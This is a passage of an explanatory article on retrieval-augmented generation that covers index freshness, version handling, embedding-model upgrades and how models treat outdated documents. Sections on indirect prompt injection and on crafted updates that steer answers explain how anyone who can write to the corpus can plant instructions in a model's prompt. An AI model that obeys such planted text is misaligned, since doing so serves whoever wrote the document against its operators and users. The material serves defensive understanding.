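# Prompts built from retrieved documents: keeping them current, testing them and securing them

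## How is a prompt built from retrieved documents, and how does it differ from a fixed one?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it starts from. In the simplest applications, a developer writes almost all of the prompt in advance, with instructions, perhaps some reference facts, and a gap for the user's question. Apart from the question, this fixed prompt is identical on every call. Many applications now leave a second gap, which software fills during the call with passages fetched from a collection of documents to produce an assembled prompt. Having a model answer from documents fetched for the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

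Developers build prompts from retrieved documents to give a model information it didn't get in training. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a trained model has no knowledge of a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Further training could supply some of this information, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, which many vendors withhold, and it degrades abilities the model already had.

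An online shop with an assistant that answers customers' questions might extend its refund period from 30 days after delivery to 60. If the 30 days is written into a fixed prompt, a developer has to change it. With an assembled prompt, someone edits the returns page, the software fetches the new wording, and the assistant's answer should change too, though there are several steps between the edit and the answer.

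The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a search component to BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters (tiny by present standards), and gave it Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. The generator processed the question with one passage at a time. The system then added up the probabilities of each possible answer, weighted by how relevant the passage was:

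p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y the answer, and the sum runs over the best few passages z. Today's usual arrangement is cruder. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the default is to paste the question and all the passages into a single prompt, which requires no change to the model and works with any model that accepts a long enough input.

### Preparing the documents

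*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) divides the process into a phase that runs over the documents in advance and a phase that runs for each question. The first phase starts with the corpus, the whole collection of documents the system can retrieve from. For the shop, this might be its help pages, product descriptions and customer reviews. Software converts the web pages, PDFs and tables into plain text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping headings, dates and authorship attached to the text.

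Whole documents make poor units of search, so the software splits them into passages called chunks. A chunk has to be large enough to carry its context but small enough to match a narrow question (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*). Lewis and colleagues used chunks of 100 words. The textbook suggests 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 10 to 15 per cent.

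Information can be lost when documents are cut into chunks. The experiments in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used chunks of 80 to 140 tokens without overlap and discarded fragments shorter than about 20. If the only line stating the shop's new refund period were left over after a page's last full chunk, a filter like that would delete it. The experimenters recorded, for each chunk size, whether the right answer was still present after chunking.

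An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The small embedding model in the same experiments produces 384 numbers per chunk. In an example from Oche and colleagues, a question about "financial earnings" can retrieve a chunk about "quarterly revenue" even though the two phrases share no words. The software stores the embeddings and the chunks in an index, which is a searchable copy of the corpus. An edit to the returns page therefore doesn't reach the prompts until someone or a scheduled job refreshes the index.

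Many systems also keep a keyword index, because embeddings handle paraphrase well but rare strings less well. Tang and colleagues consider exact word matching safer for identifiers, proper names and code. For example, a customer who asks about order 48213 needs that exact order.

### From the question to the prompt

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. Some systems rewrite the question first. They may add synonyms, split it into parts, or have a model guess an answer and then search with the guess. Tang and colleagues note that a bad rewrite weakens the answer without any sign that something went wrong.

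The retriever, the component that ranks chunks against the question, now compares the question's embedding q with each chunk's embedding c. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| × |c|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, and a customer's question, "How long do I have to send back a jacket?", had the embedding (3, 4, 0), whose length is 5.

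| Chunk | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers may return any item for a full refund within 60 days of delivery. | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Refunds go to the original payment card, usually within five working days. | (0, 8, 6) | 10 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Our jackets contain recycled polyester. | (3, 0, 4) | 5 | 9 | 0.36 |

The retriever keeps only the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k. With k = 2, the returns policy and the payment rule go into the prompt and the polyester chunk does not. Dividing by length matters in this example because the raw dot product would rank the payment rule first. Some systems scale every embedding to length 1 before indexing, so that both measures give the same ranking.

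The score measures how closely a page's subject matches the query. It doesn't reflect whether the page is accurate or current, so an old page that still contained the 30-day promise would probably score almost the same as the new one.

Larger systems search in two rounds. In the textbook's sample program a fast search fetches 200 candidates, a slower and more accurate model re-ranks them, and the best eight go forward. Software then inserts the winners into a template. Here is the shop's fixed prompt, as it stood before anyone updated it:

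> You answer customers' questions for an online shop. Customers may return any item for a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
>
> Question: How long do I have to send back a jacket?

And here is an assembled prompt for the same question, after the edit to the returns page has reached the index:

> You answer customers' questions for an online shop. Answer using only the context.
>
> Context: Customers may return any item for a full refund within 60 days of delivery. Refunds go to the original payment card, usually within five working days.
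>
> Question: How long do I have to send back a jacket?

The developer wrote 13 words of instructions here, and the retriever supplied 26. In real prompts, retrieved text often makes up an even larger share. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest sending the model six to twelve passages, which is 1,800 to 6,000 tokens at their chunk sizes.

Last, the model generates the answer. It can still draw on what it learned in training, even when the prompt tells it to use only the context. On one standard test set, Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Kim and colleagues write that the model cannot compensate when retrieval misses the relevant information. The 2020 result suggests that this is too strong for general knowledge, but it seems about right for one shop's refund period, which the model has no good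 way of knowing and can only guess.

### What the prompt depends on

Write q for the customer's question. A fixed prompt is a constant text c with the question attached:

P(q) = c + q

An assembled prompt has more inputs:

P(q, t) = T(q, R(q, C_t))

C_t is the corpus as the index holds it at time t. R is the retriever, including its embedding model, its similarity measure and the number k. T is the template, including its standing instructions. Anyone with a copy of c can work out the fixed prompt for any question, but working out an assembled prompt requires the question, the template, the retriever and the state of the corpus at that moment.

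A prompt built from retrieved documents can stay current if its index is updated, because C_t can change while the template, the retriever and the model stay the same. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They built one index from each date's Wikipedia and asked the same system who held each post. With the 2016 index it named 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. When the dates did not match, it named only 12 per cent of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and 4 per cent of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index, which was two years out of date. Replacing the index therefore updated the answers without retraining, but the system was still wrong about three times in ten with the right index.

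A reviewer can read c once, approve it, and know what the model will receive apart from the question. With retrieval, the reviewer can read the template and each document, but nobody has read the full prompt before it runs, because it is assembled only when a question arrives. A help centre cut into 1,000 chunks, with k = 3, allows about 166 million different sets of retrieved text, even if nobody edits a page. Hardly any of these sets will ever occur, and which ones do depends on questions that customers have not asked yet. The combination can affect how each document reads. For example, a returns policy that is clear by itself may read differently next to a clearance-sale page that rules out refunds.

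Anyone who can write to the corpus can write part of the prompt. Lewis and colleagues listed "human-writable" memory among the advantages of their design, meaning that people could update the system by editing documents. The formula does not restrict who can do this. If the shop indexes its customers' reviews, a review that ranks in the top-k for a question becomes part of the prompt for that question. The reviewer needs no access to the template, the model or the shop's servers.

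### One sequence of tokens

Who wrote the passages matters partly because a standard model has no mechanism that guarantees it will treat them purely as reference material. Software turns the instructions and passages into one sequence of tokens, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a token gets the same numbers whether it appears in the developer's instructions or in a retrieved page. Developers mark the difference only indirectly, with words such as "Context:" or special marker tokens, and the model has to infer from these which text to obey and which to process.

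David C compares language models with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine distinguishes commands from data, and a programmer can pass it a customer's input in a form that it will never execute. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Someone can therefore plant instructions in a document that a model will later process, which is called indirect prompt injection.

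Zverev and colleagues measured how well models separate instructions from data, using a test of 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and a text to apply it to. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it appears among the instructions and ignores it when it appears in the text. They trained ordinary models with marker tokens and an explanation of which part was which, and trained modified versions of the same models on the same data. The modification rotates the numbers that represent each data token by a fixed quarter turn, so that the model can distinguish the two kinds of text from the first layer onward. The modified versions scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher, depending on the model. These were small open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the results are weak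 evidence about the largest commercial systems. But since the training was the same, a good part of the weakness in the ordinary versions must come from how such models represent their input.

### The forms in use in 2026

The shop's assistant has a private index. The operator chooses the documents in it, runs the retriever and decides when to refresh it. This arrangement is the easiest to reason about, and the operator can at least list everything that might enter a prompt.

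With live web search, C_t in the formula becomes whatever part of the web the search engine has indexed. The application controls neither the documents nor their ranking, and almost anyone can publish a page. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the report of a research seminar held in September 2025, Hagen, Mothe and colleagues describe how search engines have moved from listing links to writing answers with references, beginning with services such as You Chat, Bing Chat and Perplexity.

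In both of these forms, the software may search only once, at a point the designer fixed. In an agent, the model chooses each next action, so it can decide as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. If asked about the jacket, it might fetch the returns policy, find an exception for sale items, and search again to check whether the jacket was on sale. Because the second query depends on the first prompt, a misleading passage in that prompt can affect which documents the agent fetches next. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a typical agent as five stages, from interpreting the request to writing the final answer, in which each stage's output becomes the context for the next. Tang and colleagues think a fixed sequence may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions, and the question about the refund period seems to be one.

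Some systems also retrieve their own earlier outputs. Tang and colleagues describe one, Self-Memory, that uses them as material for new outputs. An agent that keeps notes between sessions and looks them up later does much the same. The system itself can then write to its corpus, in addition to the people who already could. If the shop's assistant noted in March that the refund period was 30 days, that note can be retrieved in June with a high similarity score, even though no returns page supports it.

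## How are the retrieved documents kept current?

Someone can change the shop's refund period from 30 days to 60 by editing one page. Before customers get the new answer, software has to detect the edit, replace the affected index entries and discard anything it saved from the old text. These steps are routine, and their main drawbacks are expense and delay. A harder problem arises when last year's announcement or an agent's note from March still gives 30 days, because the index then holds both rules and similarity search can't reliably choose between them.

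### From an edit to the index

Comparing hashes of the old and new text is a quick way to detect an edit. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short code, called a hash, that changes if even one character of the text does. The system in *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) stores a hash for every chunk. When a document is submitted again, the system reuses the embeddings of chunks whose hashes it already has and runs only the rest through the embedding model.

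*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a blunter routine, which is to delete every chunk of the old document and then cut, embed and insert the new text. Deleting first matters when a document gets shorter. If the old returns page filled five chunks and the new one fills four, a program that only overwrites chunks one to four leaves the fifth in the index, and that chunk may contain the 30-day promise. When the shop takes a page down, its chunks also need deleting, because no new text arrives to trigger their removal. For news or market data, the guide suggests an expiry date after which software removes the chunks.

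Reusing unchanged chunks saves less work when an edit moves the boundaries between them. If a program cuts a page every 300 tokens and someone adds a sentence near the top, the unchanged text below it falls into different chunks, which need new embeddings. Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions*, measured this effect on 116 English and Chinese Wikipedia articles, each in two successive revisions. Cutting at fixed lengths meant re-embedding 57 per cent of the text in English and 68 per cent in Chinese. Cutting at paragraph breaks where possible reduced this to 38 and 56 per cent. In one English article, an edit to 0.13 per cent of the text meant re-embedding 49 per cent of it with fixed lengths and 8 per cent with paragraphs. The choice of method hardly affected how often the search found the right evidence.

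For a shop, these savings are tiny. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) lists the price of one small commercial embedding model as $0.02 per million tokens, so embedding a whole help centre of 1,000 chunks of 400 tokens each costs less than one cent. The savings matter for collections of many millions of documents that change every day.

Some indexes also contain text derived from the documents. A hierarchical index stores summaries of groups of documents, and a search starts at the summaries and moves down to the documents. *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (2025) points out that adding or deleting a document can invalidate the summaries above it. The paper tests a shortcut that attaches a new document to the best-matching group without updating the group's summary. This avoids a rebuild, but a summary that mentions 30-day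 refunds will still mention them after the source page changes.

### Replacing the embedding model

An operator who switches embedding models has to embed all the documents again, because embeddings from different models, or even from different versions of one model, are not comparable. The 17th number in one embedding doesn't correspond to the 17th number in the other.

The standard way to change the embedding model is a blue-green rebuild. The old index keeps serving while software embeds the corpus with the new model and builds a second index, and then the operator switches traffic to the new one. For hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days of computing on specialised chips, according to *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Until the switch, every edit has to go into both indexes. If a change to the returns page reached only the old one, the switch would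 bring back the 30-day rule.

Researchers have proposed ways to keep using the old index. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trains a small transformation that maps the new model's query embeddings into the old model's space. This recovered 95 to 99 per cent of the recall (the share of relevant documents found) of a full re-embedding. Zhao and colleagues argue that an adapter should instead be compared with the old model, which an operator can keep using by doing nothing. In one typical upgrade they tested, the old model placed 83.4 per cent of the relevant documents in its top ten and the new one 88.1 per cent. An adapter would have needed about 95 per cent of the new model's recall to match the old model, but the best of five kinds reached 64 per cent. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model only within one family of large embedding models, and by a margin too small to count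 as an improvement.

Another approach lets the old index nominate candidates for each question, say 50. The new model embeds any it has not embedded yet and re-ranks them. In the same upgrade this came within a quarter of a percentage point of the new model's recall after embedding 26 per cent of the corpus. Zhao and colleagues proved a limit on the work this requires. With N documents, K candidates per question and m questions, the expected share of the corpus embedded so far is at most

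1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For a million documents, 50 candidates and about 7,000 questions, the limit is 29 per cent. The measured shares were lower, at 25 to 27 per cent, because some documents are candidates for many questions. But this only postpones the work, because the new model has to embed every document before the operator can retire the old index.

### Saved answers and saved model states

To save time and money, many systems store answers or search results and reuse them when the same or a similar question comes in. A customer can therefore receive an outdated answer even when the index is current. The usual safeguard is an expiry time. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) argues that expiry times are impractical where data must be very fresh. A short one makes the system repeat work for items that have not changed, while a long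 one lets old items through.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of setting expiry times for saved answers drawn from the web. One method adjusts the expiry time to how often the source sites change, and another halves it when the question contains a word that refers to time. The comparison counts a reused answer as outdated if the hash of its source page has changed, which somewhat overstates the problem because many edits don't affect the answer. An operator who controls the documents doesn't have to guess when an answer will become outdated. If the system records which documents each answer used, the program that updates the index can also delete every saved answer that used a changed document.

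Some systems store the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token of a document, called the key-value cache, and load them for the next question instead of processing the document again. Each token's numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so if "30" becomes "60" near the top of a long policy document, the stored numbers for the rest of the document are also out of date.

In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) tested whether one can leave such a stored text unchanged and add a correction beside it. The test used Llama 3.1 8B and only questions that the model answered correctly from the corrected text and wrongly from the old one. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction about a third of the time when it was the only one supplied. When the prompt held 512 updates, only one of them relevant, the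 share fell to 9 per cent. Retrieving just the most relevant updates raised it to 24 per cent. Writing the correction into the stored numbers worked no better than pasting it as text.

The wording of the correction made a large difference. The model used the correction 93 per cent of the time when it repeated the question it was meant to answer. But the model also adopted a false value 88 per cent of the time when the update named the question in a similar way, so anyone who can write such an update can steer the answer.

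Rebuilding a stored state is more reliable than adding corrections alongside it. Shepard measured how much training a rebuild takes for a compressed state that is produced by training. The experiment started with one patient's records and added another patient's in each of 13 rounds. Training on only the new records took about a fifteenth as much training as starting afresh, but after 13 rounds the result was no better than never updating, within the precision of the test. Mixing in half of the earlier training material preserved quality with about half the training of a fresh start. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a stored state needs a rebuild whenever its source changes and that corrections are a temporary fix.

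### How often to refresh

When someone saves a page, the shop's publishing software can notify the index, which is then updated within seconds or minutes. Other people's websites don't send these notices, so the system has to check them at intervals. Search engines faced this problem in the 1990s, and *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) calculates how current a copy is under a given schedule of checks.

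Suppose a document changes at random, λ times a day on average, and each change is independent of the last. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The probability that the document has not changed t days after a refresh is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the T days between refreshes gives the fraction of time F for which the copy is current:

F = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a document changes once every 30 days on average and its copy is refreshed weekly, λT is 7/30, or about 0.233, and F is about 0.89, so the copy is outdated about 11 per cent of the time. A prompt usually draws on several documents. If it uses five such documents, with independent changes and refresh times, the probability that all of them are current is F⁵.

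| Refresh | One document outdated | At least one of five outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 37% | 90% |
| Weekly | 11% | 44% |
| Daily | 1.6% | 8% |
| Hourly | 0.07% | 0.3% |

For short intervals, a single document is outdated for roughly λT/2 of the time, so refreshing twice as often halves that share. If one weekly job refreshes all five documents at once, the 44 per cent falls to 41, because the copies then tend to be current at the same times. If refreshes instead happen at random moments, once a week on average, a single document is outdated 19 per cent of the time rather than 11. Any further delay, such as holding new documents back for a security check, increases these figures.

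Cho and Garcia-Molina checked the assumption of random change by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes matched the prediction closely. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) still describes random change as the standard assumption in this field. The assumption probably fits a shop's policies less well, since a shop may rewrite several on the same day. The formula also gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new refund period.

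Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that when refreshes are limited, allocating them in proportion to how often each page changes gives a less current collection than refreshing every page equally often. In their example, one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and only one refresh a day is available. By their rough estimate, refreshing the faster-changing page adds about 40 minutes of having a current copy, because the page soon changes again, while refreshing the slower one adds about six hours. For five pages that change between one and five times a day, with five refreshes to share among them, the best schedule never refreshes the fastest-changing page. These results treat all pages as equally important, so a shop would be right to make an exception for its returns page.

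A page that changes too fast for any schedule, such as one showing stock levels, is better looked up live. The software fetches the page when the question arrives, so the copy is only seconds old, but every question then needs an extra request, and the customer has to wait for it. Live web search relies on a search engine's index, so its results can be older. If the application uses the extracts stored in the index instead of fetching the pages, the formula applies again, with the search engine's T.

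### Why similarity cannot tell old from new

An index can match the corpus exactly and still return the old rule, because the corpus may contain it, for example in the shop's archived terms or in a blog post that announced them. The customer's question about the jacket contains neither 30 nor 60, so the two versions of the rule score almost the same, and small differences in wording determine which ranks higher.

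Replacing any stored statement that is very similar to a new one seems to be an unreliable way to catch the conflict on arrival, because similarity barely distinguishes contradictions from repetitions. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, tested this idea on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Contradictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the original statement, and repetitions had 0.80. When used to pick out the repetitions from all the other pairs, similarity scored 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, with 22 contradictions, but the explanation is general, because changing a number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

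A retriever can rank the right version's page low even when the question names that version. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked for the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library, although the setting first appeared in version 2.1. The retriever ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because the later pages all discuss the setting and "2.0" has little effect on the embedding.

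### Using dates in the ranking

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measures how often similarity search returns an old value and how well the common remedies work. It uses 892 facts from the public database Wikidata whose values changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a country's head of government. Murshed used 424 for tuning and 468 for testing. Each value becomes a dated statement in the index, and each question asks for the current value without naming it. Wikidata's dates determine which value is right.

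Plain similarity search ranked an old value first on 53 per cent of the questions and the current value first on 46 per cent. About nine in ten of the facts had just two versions, so this is close to chance. Keyword search did slightly worse.

The simplest remedy is to re-rank by date. Putting the newer of the two most similar statements first raised the share of questions with the current value on top to 92.5 per cent. The share was only 53 per cent for the 45 facts with three or more versions, because the current version was often missing from the two candidates. Taking more candidates would help with those facts, but it would also let in newer statements about something else.

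A gentler method adds a recency term to the score. Grofsky (2025), in *Solving Freshness in RAG*, uses

score = α · cos(q, c) + (1 − α) · 0.5^(age/h)

where cos(q, c) is the usual similarity between question and chunk, α is its weight, and h is the half-life, the time in which the recency term halves. The defaults are α = 0.7 and h = 14 days. Suppose the old and new refund rules both have a similarity of 0.96, and that the old one is a year old and the new one a week old. The old rule then scores 0.67 and the new one 0.88, so the right one wins.

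The same formula can displace an old rule that is still valid. Suppose that, a year later, nobody has edited the 60-day rule and its score has fallen to 0.67. If someone edits the page about payment cards, that page scores 0.75 and ranks above the rule, even though its similarity is only 0.64. In a test of finding the latest relevant entry in security logs, Grofsky's method was 100 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 67 per cent when α was 0.9 or more. The newest log entry on a subject is usually the one people want, which is not true of policies. On Murshed's facts, a similar recency term ranked the current value first 78 per cent of the time.

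### Removing the old version

Both methods reorder the results and can leave the old version in the prompt. After date re-ranking, the top five statements still contained both an old value and the current one for 97 per cent of Murshed's questions. The alternative is to keep one entry per fact in the index and replace it when a new statement arrives.

Murshed tested whether this matters by giving the top five statements to two language models, Qwen2.5 (14 billion parameters) and the larger GLM-4.6, and scoring their answers. All figures are percentages of the 468 questions.

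| Method | Current value first | Old and current both in top five | Qwen2.5 correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Qwen2.5 correct, dates shown | GLM-4.6 correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Re-ranking by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Overwriting, matched by name | 97.2 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.0 |
| Lookup by name, newest first, old versions kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
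| Lookup by name, newest first, old versions overwritten | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Re-ranking by date doubled the share of questions for which the current value came first, but Qwen2.5 answered fewer questions correctly than before. The last two rows isolate the cause, because both methods returned the same first statement on every question and differed only in the other four. Filling those four places with old versions lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. Testing only the first result would have missed this difference.

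When Murshed printed the year beside each statement, the gap disappeared for Qwen2.5 and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6. If the dates are reliable, showing them in the prompt works nearly as well as removing the old versions and takes almost no effort. The evidence comes from two models, one prompt format and short templated statements. Real pages are messier, and a page's date may only be that of a minor correction.

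Overwriting keeps whichever version arrives last, even if it is older. When Murshed reversed the arrival order of the last two versions for a tenth of the facts, the current value came first for 88 per cent of questions, down from 97. With half of the facts reversed, the figure fell to 49 per cent. In the shop, this could happen if someone imported an archive of old help pages after the new rule was in the index. The prompt would then contain only the old 30-day rule. Comparing dates before overwriting prevents this, unless the dates are wrong.

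### Recognising the same fact

Before the software can overwrite anything, it has to decide which stored statement the new one replaces. This was easy in the results above because every statement contained the subject's full name, which a program could match against a list. Murshed then let later statements use short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard. With exact name matching, the share of questions for which the current value came first fell from 97 to 17 per cent. With a similarity threshold, a common choice in systems of this kind, the share fell from 86 to 51 per cent.

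Asking a language model to decide did not help. GLM-4.6 received the new statement and the four most similar stored ones, and had to identify which, if any, concerned the same fact. It scored 85 per cent with full names and 46 per cent with short forms. The right candidate was usually among the four, but the model often answered that none matched. This test used a single prompt without a list of names, so a better set-up might do more. A conventional program with a complete table of aliases reached 78 per cent, five points below a program that Murshed supplied with the correct matches. Also using the table to interpret the question raised the figure to 91 per cent.

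Matching old and new versions of a rule would be harder still in a shop's documents. "Customers may return any item within 30 days" and "You now have two months to change your mind" are versions of one rule but share hardly any words. "Customers may return sale items within 14 days" looks much more like the first sentence, but it is a separate rule. A program that fails to match the first two sentences leaves both return periods in the index. If it wrongly merges the sale rule with the general one, it deletes a rule that still applies.

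Murshed also ran existing memory software on 150 of the facts and found that some of it did not apply its own updates. An older release of Mem0, a memory system for agents, replaced outdated entries with new ones. A newer release only added entries, and ranked the current value first on 18 per cent of the questions. Another system, Graphiti, correctly marked most old statements as no longer valid, but its default search did not use the marks. Changing the search to use them raised its score from 35 to 83 per cent. An operator should therefore test whether features meant to keep facts current work in the installed release.

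### Keeping the history

If an old statement is marked as superseded instead of deleted, a wrong match can be undone. In Murshed's comparison, this method was as accurate as overwriting when the matching was good, but it needed about twice as many entries.

Yadav built MemStrata on this principle. It breaks a simple statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080". If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different object, the system gives the old statement an end date and a link to its successor, and searches then skip the old statement. The tests covered changes in software, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15 to 40 per cent of cases with ordinary retrieval and in 0 to 3 per cent with MemStrata. However, each test had only 20 to 30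 cases, and the statements came from templates that suit the replacement rule. For ordinary prose, MemStrata falls back on similarity and a language model's judgement, which Yadav reports is unreliable.

*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) uses the same change from 30 to 60 days as an example. Its system stores a start and end date with each chunk and lowers the chunk's score outside that period. On a test with 138 questions about invented policies, the system reduced the share of answers based on old text from 35 to 13 per cent. Some answers still use old text, partly because the dates account for only a quarter of the score, so an old chunk that is similar enough to the question can outrank a current one.

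VersionRAG filters strictly by version. When indexing, it records which document and version each chunk belongs to. A language model then works out which version a question concerns, and VersionRAG searches only chunks from that version. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested it on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documentation. Depending on the language model, ordinary retrieval answered 34 to 58 per cent correctly and VersionRAG 84 to 94 per cent. (An earlier version of the paper reported 58 and 90 per cent, which Xu quotes.) On successive versions of British laws, ordinary retrieval answered 21 to 26 per cent correctly and VersionRAG 68 to 75 per cent.

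Most of the gain came from the filter. With one of the models, ordinary retrieval scored 40.5 per cent, a simple filter on version labels 85.5 and the full system 94.4. The full system also stores the versions as a graph in which each version links to the next. It compares neighbouring versions in advance and records the differences as separate entries. This lets it answer questions such as "When did the refund period change?", even when no single page contains the answer. For example, the old page may give 30 days and the new one 60, while neither mentions the change.

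The index needs such a history if the shop's new rule covers only purchases made after the change. The 30-day rule then still applies to earlier purchases, and an index that had overwritten it would give some customers a wrong answer. Customers will know roughly when they bought the jacket, but probably not which version of the terms was in force. VersionRAG cannot yet convert dates into versions, so the start and end dates that Yadav and Xu attach to each statement suit this case better.

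## What does a model do when retrieved text is outdated or contradictory?

Even a well-kept index will sometimes put the old refund rule into a prompt, alone or next to the new one. Retrieved text can also contradict what the model learned in training. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested this by swapping names in passages to make the answers false, and found that models tended to stick to the answers they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that those swaps were too crude a test, because models readily followed contrary text when it was coherent and convincing, as *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) recounts.

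Retrieval is useful only if the model uses the retrieved text over its own guess, as the shop's assistant must when the returns page gives a different period. But this also means that an outdated page can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When the only document is out of date

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 questions whose right answer had changed (87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms) and verified each change against dated official sources. For example, in 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, ending four decades in which courts deferred to federal agencies. Each question comes with one document that supports the current answer and one that supports the old answer.

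The model first answers without any document. If it is right, it answers again with the outdated document in the prompt, and the answer counts as "poisoned" if it is no longer right:

P = (right without retrieval, but not with the old document) / (right without retrieval)

This leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. The word "poisoned" is a little misleading, because these documents were once correct and nobody planted them.

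When the prompt introduced the old document only by its year, Llama-3.1-8B lost 30 per cent of its 53 correct answers to medical questions, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 37 per cent of its 51. Ahmed and colleagues then added an instruction to use the document and, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". With that instruction, the losses rose to 66 per cent for Llama and 75 per cent for Qwen. Each model got 19 more answers wrong, and no answers improved.

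Both are small models from 2024, but larger models in the same families did no better. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91 per cent of its right medical answers and Qwen2.5-72B lost 85 per cent. The four models lost the smallest share of right answers on software questions, at 17 to 35 per cent. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from 2026, answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly in every field without retrieval. One outdated document, apparently with the same instruction, overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to support firm conclusions, and it isn't clear why medicine was so much worse.

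Six Llama and Qwen models received current medical documents and an instruction to follow them. They then correctly answered 97 to 100 per cent of the questions they had got wrong without retrieval, and got none of the others wrong.

The 30 and 37 per cent figures are the better measure of the models' own judgement, because a model that follows an old document when told to is obeying an instruction. But developers often write such instructions, as in the shop's template ("Answer using only the context"), so the higher figures may be closer to what happens in deployed systems.

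Telling the model to trust its memory instead would not solve the problem. Without documents, the 12 models in the study got 88 to 100 per cent of long-settled medical reversals right but only 61 to 90 per cent of recent ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any rule that always favours the document or always favours the model's memory. Memory is fairly reliable for well-known subjects and poor for obscure ones, and retrieved pages can be jokes or satire. The paper proposes weighing the two by how likely the retrieved context is to be right. The model can only guess one shop's refund period, so it should always use the document for that. But if the only chunk retrieved is outdated, the model has no knowledge with which to correct it, and the assistant will presumably answer "30 days".

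Asking the model whether a document is outdated seems to be of little use, at least with small models. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. The label also didn't predict how the model would answer. Of the 53 questions it could answer without a document, it got 35 wrong when told to follow a document that it had separately labelled as superseded.

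### Dates and periods of validity

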